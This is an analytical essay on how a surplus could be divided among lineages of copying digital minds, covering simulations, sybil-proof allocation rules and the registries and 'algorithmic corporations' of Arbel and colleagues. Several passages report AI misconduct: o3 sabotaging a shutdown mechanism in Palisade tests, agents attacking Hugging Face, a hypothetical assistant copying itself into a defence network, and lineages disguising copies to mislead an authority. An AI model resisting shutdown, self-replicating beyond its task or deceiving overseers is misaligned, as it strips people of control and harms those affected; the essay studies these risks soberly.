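
He compared three sets of starting principles. Altruists send at least half their beer to humans. Enforcers do the same and trade only with farms that promise to send at least 40 percent. Norm enforcers also require those farms to be selective about their own trading partners. The table shows totals over 100 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

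| Starting principles | Trades completed | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans | Fraction invested in expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 86% |
| Enforcers | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 78% |
| Norm enforcers | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 73% |

In the last 20 rounds, humans received only about 6 percent of the beer under all three. A farm that gives away half of its beer can expect to win only half as many new farms as one that invests everything, so selfish farms spread. Refusing to trade with selfish farms slows their spread but also reduces production. The norm enforcers made almost a quarter less beer than the altruists, and humans received hardly more from them than from the simpler enforcers.

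A mathematical version of the simulation shows why enforcement breaks down. If almost every farm enforces the rule, a selfish farm finds few partners and usually disappears. But chance sometimes produces several selfish farms at once, and they can trade with each other. With ten farms and a rule of sharing half, a single selfish farm eventually takes over a population of enforcers about 2.6 percent of the time, while a single enforcer takes over a selfish population only about 0.005 percent of the time. If such changes keep occurring, the population is selfish almost all the time.

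Chassang found that a more flexible rule sustained more sharing, and for longer, than the other rules in the simulation. Under this rule, pragmatic enforcers share with humans and exclude others only while they hold a large enough majority. Otherwise they concentrate on expanding. A lineage could similarly limit its copies only while most other lineages did the same.

Some features of the simulation speed up the decline. The high rates of closure and random change were chosen to save computing time, and the instructions for revising principles emphasised productive information such as crop yields. The farms can also only give beer away or use it to expand, whereas a lineage could keep its surplus and enjoy it. Chassang compares the model with a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Official accounts do not suggest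 that those agents used captured resources to run more copies of themselves. He thinks it more likely that ideas spread from agent to agent.

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied much simpler programs, which started as random strings of 32 bytes. The 16,384 programs received energy every round and spent it on each instruction they carried out. They met in pairs, and a program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner with its own code. It could also steal its partner's energy, but a fifth of what it took was lost.

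Programs that could copy themselves emerged from the random code, and stealing became rare even though it always brought an immediate gain. A pair of programs runs more slowly when its combined energy is low, so a thief that drains its partner may run out of energy before it finishes copying itself. When Jha and colleagues doubled the amount taken in each theft from 16 to 32 units, thieves became less common. Stealing stayed rare even when partners met at random and could not remember one another. But when some programs received much more energy than others, only populations whose members interacted with their neighbours kept their energy and complexity, while randomly mixed populations declined into simpler programs.

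The programs restrained themselves only from stealing. Those the researchers call cooperative still reproduced by erasing others, and the number of places remained fixed. The experiment shows that competitors can evolve restraint without foresight or agreements when they quickly suffer from the damage they do. But under a per-head rule with many lineages, almost all of the damage from a lineage's copying falls on others.

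### When competitors held back

Competitors spent most of the prize or more wherever there were many of them, each could gain by expanding, and none could make the others stop. This held for laboratory groups of nine, open fisheries and Bitcoin miners, although they differed greatly in skill and in what they competed for. The exact fraction that the contest model predicts is less reliable, because people in laboratories usually spent more than that and the field evidence is too rough to distinguish 90 percent from 100.

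Competitors held back for several reasons. Halibut crews stopped racing once extra effort no longer brought them a larger share. Laboratory contestants held back when they could talk to each other, and language-model agents did when they were told to cooperate and shown one another's bids. The pragmatic enforcers held back only while enough others did. In the machine-code experiment, thieves ran out of the energy they needed to reproduce.

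A few lineages that could talk and count one another's instances might therefore agree not to copy. Such an agreement would be much less secure if anyone could start a new lineage or hide a copy. In the halibut fishery, restraint lasted among many competitors because the government had decided who held a share and enforced their catch limits.

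## Can copies be told apart from independent newcomers?

To give each lineage of digital minds a fixed share, a government would have to know which minds descend from which, and every lineage would have a reason to mislead it. The government could settle who held a share of Alaska's halibut because boat owners are people, who are fairly easy to count.

Suppose four lineages share 1,000 units equally, and an independent newcomer can join on the same terms. One lineage makes a copy, alters it slightly and registers it as a newcomer. Five registered lineages now receive 200 units each, and the copier controls two of them. It gets 400 units instead of 250, as in the opening case, where the rule counted instances. With m lineages, the copier's share rises from 1/m to 2/(m + 1).

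The other lineages can do the same, so competition shifts from making copies to founding lineages. If founding one takes 10 units, the earlier formula gives 75 registered lineages, which use 750 units in total. The waste is 75 percent, the same as under a per-head rule.

An authority could refuse all newcomers, but then independent minds would get nothing. If it admits some, it needs a test to detect disguised copies. Suppose the test catches nine out of ten. The first successful disguise is worth 150 units, so an attempt gains 15 units on average and uses 10, and the lineage can alter a rejected copy and try again. A stricter test would catch more copies, but it would also turn away more independent minds that resemble an existing one.

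### Why ancestry is hard to trace

An authority that can inspect two minds' software can easily tell if one is an exact copy of the other, but retraining makes copies harder to recognise. Suppose a mind replaces a random 1 percent of its parameters, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, every month. After ten years, it has kept about 30 percent of the originals. If it still belongs to its old lineage, then a copy that has changed just as much should belong to it too. If a mind counts as new after some amount of change, a lineage can retrain its copies by that amount so that they count as new.

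Developers can also merge two trained networks into one. If a merged mind counts as a new lineage, four lineages can found six more, one from each possible pair. If it belongs to both parents' lineages, it could draw half its support from each, and neither would gain a share. The authority would then need a reliable record of both parents.

It would also have to decide how far back to look. A company might train one base model and sell thousands of customised versions. It isn't obvious whether those versions should split one share because they come from the same base model, or get one share each, which would give the company thousands.

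*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the problem through liability law, which requires establishing which AI caused a harm. In the paper's opening example, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow home network. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI calls, some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can say how many AIs were involved.

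They propose counting AIs by their goals, and illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on for both, so the law has to treat them as one.

Arbel and colleagues do not discuss dividing a surplus, but the same reasoning would count a heavily altered copy as part of its original's lineage if the copy still served the same project. An exact copy that wanted units for itself would be a newcomer. This fits the contest model, in which a lineage is a single party only because its members work together.

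Goals are even harder to check than ancestry, though. Arbel and colleagues point out that hardly anyone who can read a network's parameters knows what they mean, and that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. A lineage that wanted two shares could also tell its members to disagree in public so that their goals seemed different.

There is a little evidence on whether AI systems care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves. But these are 2025 models, and o3 also resisted less after a small change in wording, so this evidence would be a weak basis for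 deciding which AI systems share an entitlement.

### Races before a cut-off date

An authority could avoid judging newcomers by fixing the list of lineages on a certain date, after which descendants would share their ancestor's entitlement. But if lineages know the date in advance, they will rush to register new lineages before it, as they would before a final head count. Suppose the list will determine shares of 10,000 units over ten years. If founding a lineage costs 10 units, the four original lineages will register 750 lineages between them and spend 7,500 units.

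A surprise announcement of a past date avoids this, as it did for Uniswap's token gift, but lineages may guess that the announcement is coming. If they see a one-in-ten chance that the current list will become permanent, the expected prize is 1,000 units, and they will spend 750 units on founding lineages. So the date has to fall before anyone expected a division. The authority then needs trustworthy records from that time, which lineages would have a reason to forge.

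### Dividing a surplus without knowing who is who

Some rules still work when the authority cannot tell whether two claimants are the same party. Economists call a rule false-name-proof if no party can do better than by taking part under one identity and reporting its preferences honestly, whatever the others do.

Much of the early work concerned online auctions. Suppose two hours of computing time are for sale, and each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders. One bidder offers 100 for both hours together. A second values the pair at only 80, so it should lose. But it can bid under two names, offering 80 for the first hour under one and 80 for the second hour under the other, and win with a total of 160. If one of these names were removed, the remaining bidders could get a total value of 100. With that name present they get 80, so each name pays 20. The second bidder therefore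 gets both hours for 40, even though the first valued them more highly.

Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, credit Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) with proving that no auction for combinations of goods can be both false-name-proof and Pareto-efficient. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

Dividing a surplus is simpler, because every party just wants as much as possible. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, worked out the most that a false-name-proof rule can pay when false identities are free. Let s(n) be what each identity receives when n of them claim a share. A party that adds a second identity gets 2 × s(n + 1) instead of s(n). It has no reason to do so only if s(n + 1) is at most half of s(n), so each additional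 claimant must halve everybody's share. If a lone claimant would get the whole surplus S, then each of n claimants can get at most

S/2^(n − 1)

The authority keeps the rest. In the next table, S is 1,000, and the last column shows the total the lineages would have left if the authority instead divided everything per head and let them compete to make cheap copies.

| Honest lineages | Equal share of the whole surplus | Most each can receive | Total paid out | Total left after a copying race |
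|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 250 | 125 | 500 | 250 |
| 6 | 167 | 31 | 188 | 167 |
| 7 | 143 | 16 | 109 | 143 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 20 | 100 |

The halving rule leaves lineages better off than the race does unless there are seven or more of them, in which case the race is better for them even though it uses up most of the surplus. However, the authority could spend the units it keeps on something else, provided that no party could get them back by adding identities.

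The rule can allow much larger payments if false identities are expensive. By the same reasoning, if each extra identity cost its maker 50 units, ten lineages could receive about 52 units each, or 518 in total instead of 20. Nobody would spend the 50 units, because nobody would gain by creating a false identity. Under a per-head rule, by contrast, making copies more expensive did not reduce the waste, because lineages still made them.

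Knowing the number of lineages would also help. An authority that knew there were ten, but not which accounts belonged to which, could offer 100 units per claim and pay nothing if an eleventh claim arrived. No lineage could then gain by adding a claim to the ten. But one spiteful party, or one genuine newcomer, could leave everybody with nothing by submitting an extra claim. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna discuss a similar rule and find that in some of its equilibria the parties receive unequal amounts or nothing.

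They also extend the result to a surplus whose parts suit some minds better than others, such as electricity at different hours. Economists call dividing such a surplus cake-cutting. A division is proportional if each of n parties gets a piece that it considers worth at least 1/n of the whole. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that if a rule never lets a party gain by lying or using false names, it cannot guarantee each party more than 1/2^(n − 1) of the cake. For four parties that is an eighth, whereas a proportional division guarantees a quarter.

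They describe a rule that reaches this limit on average. It cuts the cake into n pieces that every party considers equally valuable, then either hands them out at random or gives nobody anything. It hands them out with probability n/2^(n − 1), which is one half for four parties and about 2 percent for ten. A theorem guarantees that such a cut exists but does not show how to find it. Rules of this kind treat everyone alike, but they leave most of the surplus undistributed when there are many parties.

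### Why only an auction distributes everything

Pan and colleagues ask which rules remain if the authority must hand out the whole surplus. They consider a good that parties value differently, with each party knowing only its own value. The rule has to treat parties alike, reward honest bids, charge nothing to a party that places no value on the good, and give nobody a reason to add a false bidder. Only a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder takes everything and pays the second-highest bid, meets all these conditions.

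To see why, suppose one bidder values the good at 100 and many others value it at 60. If the rule gave the others a chance of winning, the first bidder could enter extra bids of 60 under false names and get part of that chance at a price of 60 or less. The rule removes this incentive only if it already gives the first bidder almost all of the chance of winning.

This excludes lotteries and equal shares, so distributing the whole surplus means giving up fairness towards those who cannot bid much. The winner may not gain much either. If four lineages each value the surplus at 1,000 units, the winner pays 1,000 units and the seller receives all the value. If the seller then returns the money equally per identity, the race to make copies starts again.

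More elaborate procedures do not avoid the problem. Suppose a procedure treats everyone alike and gives each party a strategy that is best whatever the others do, even if that strategy uses false names. Pan and colleagues show that a simple false-name-proof rule could always produce the same outcome.

They do find exceptions if a rule only has to ensure that a party does not expect to gain from false names when everyone else is honest. The authority can then hold a lottery among all bidders above a threshold, at a set price that rises with the number of bids. A false bid improves its maker's chances but also raises the price. If there are many bidders and their values are evenly spread, about a quarter of sales end in a lottery and the rest in an auction. To set the threshold, the authority needs a good idea of how much bidders value the good.

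### False identities that act for themselves

These results assume that one party controls all its identities, as a person might control several accounts. But copies of a digital mind could act independently of each other. If they do, even a rule that normally resists splitting may fail.

Suppose four lineages compete for 1,000 units, and each one's share is proportional to what it spends on computing power, much as in Bitcoin mining. A lineage gains nothing by spreading the same spending over several accounts, and each ends up with 62.5 units after costs. Now one lineage splits into three agents and commits itself to letting each pursue its own profit. Each of the six contestants spends less than each of the original four did, because it faces more rivals, and ends up with 27.8 units after costs. The three related agents together get 83.3 units, while each of the other lineages gets less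 than half of what it got before.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that this kind of commitment is advantageous in a broad class of contests when identities are easy to create. In their example of a market with ten rival sellers, a firm earns the most by entering as eleven independent sellers. An ordinary firm would need a way to commit to not interfering with its subsidiaries. A digital mind could make copies that each wanted to win, although they might keep their winnings.

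### Registries and identifiers

An authority may prefer to establish identities because doing without them has such serious drawbacks. Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin from thick identity. Thin identity ties an AI's actions to a responsible human, as when a bank checks who is behind an account. Thick identity separates AIs into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals.

Thin identity would be enough for a rule that gives each human owner one share, however many digital minds they run. Since humans cannot copy themselves, this rule would remove the incentive to make copies for a larger share. But the minds would have no claims of their own, and what they received would depend on their owners.

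Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry that lists each registered AI entity's owner and public keys. An AI would sign each transaction with a secret key, and the other side would check the signature against the registry in milliseconds, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The registry could also list limits on the AI, such as a ban on commitments above $10,000.

They expect voluntary registration to leave gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. So they would eventually require AIs that act in public to register and businesses to check, and would penalise those that did not comply.

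A rule based on lineages is difficult to apply because a key proves who holds it but not where the holder came from. A copy with a new key looks the same as an independent mind with a new key. The registry would have to record each copy when someone made it, and the people best placed to report the copy would often be those who would gain by not doing so.

### The algorithmic corporation

To establish thick identity, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An act legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a valid signature. The AI with the master key can issue limited keys to others, so that one copy can inspect network settings, for example, and another can spend up to $100.

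AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp owns both. An AI with the master key therefore has a reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals, since any other could spend the assets on something else. It can safely admit its copies if it wants them all to succeed together, but it will limit even an exact copy's access if it wants to be the one that succeeds. Some keyholders will misjudge whom to trust, but A-corps that give control to rivals will tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to act as single agents, without anyone having to inspect the minds inside them.

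They also argue that an A-corp discourages copying, because a new copy brings no assets and its maker has to support it from what the A-corp already owns. They make this point mainly about AIs that copy themselves to escape human control. Though they do not say so, it seems to apply to copying for a share too. If each A-corp received a fixed share of a surplus, its copies would have to divide that share, and the authority would not need to know who descended from whom.

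But this works only if founding another A-corp does not bring another share. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would set up an A-corp for every instance, because each one needs registration and capital, and a large number would be awkward to run. They note that AT&T has not spun off millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. AT&T, however, is not paid for each subsidiary it creates. If a second A-corp brought in 150 units a year, paperwork would deter few lineages. A capital requirement would work like the refundable bond discussed earlier. At 5 percent interest, the deposit would have to be 3,000 units to cancel the gain.

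Allocating shares in proportion to property or past contributions would work better for A-corps, because dividing the property or contributions between two A-corps leaves the total unchanged. An authority could also use the public record of owners to treat all of one person's A-corps as a single party, though owners might register some in their friends' names.

Arbel and colleagues address the objection that they treat AIs as if they had desires and fears. They say their scheme requires only that AIs pursue goals and change course when the costs change. The scheme is therefore useful for liability whether or not AIs are conscious, but an AI's running an A-corp is no evidence that it has welfare, or a moral claim to part of a surplus.

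Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough assets to turn against people. The reply is that an A-corp's assets are visible and the authorities can legally confiscate them, that an AI with a lawful way to earn has more to lose, and that other A-corps would help defend an order that benefits them. Confiscation works only while the authorities are stronger than the A-corp, so this reply is most convincing early on.

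A-corps might also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to humans, for instance as a basic income. Their response also relies on humans keeping the vote. If the minds inside A-corps gained a claim to the income or the vote, the authority would again have to decide how to count them.

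Human ownership limits what an A-corp can do for digital minds, because the owner can take out all its assets as dividends and close it down. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner might let productive AIs spend some of the assets on their own goals, but a mind that was no longer productive could not count on that.

### How much each rule needs to know

The next table compares what an authority would have to find out under different share rules.

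| Share rule | What the authority must know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | Which claims have a running mind behind them | Lineages race to make copies |
| Equal shares per head, with a flat charge per claim | The number of claims | The revenue must go where nobody can multiply the recipients |
| Cap on instances | Every running instance, including hidden ones | It favours those who already have permits |
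| Fixed share per lineage | Who descends from whom, including altered copies | Lineages race to found lineages if newcomers can join |
| Fixed share per lineage that existed on a past date | Who existed then, and who their descendants are | Latecomers get nothing |
| Proportional to existing claims | Who holds each claim | Minds without a claim get nothing |
| Proportional to computing power or money locked up | The amounts | It favours the rich |
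| Halving with each claimant | The number of claims | Most of the surplus goes undistributed if there are many claimants |
| Second-price auction | The bids | One party takes everything |

A flat charge requires little information if the authority collects it whenever an identity claims a share, because minds, copies and empty accounts all pay. The authority would need to know about ancestry only if it returned the revenue to lineages or tried to set each charge at exactly what a copy takes from the others.

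A fixed share for humans as a group also requires little information, because the authority only has to tell humans from machines. It can do this by checking in person that someone has a human body. That would protect the human share from copying, but lineages could still compete over the rest.
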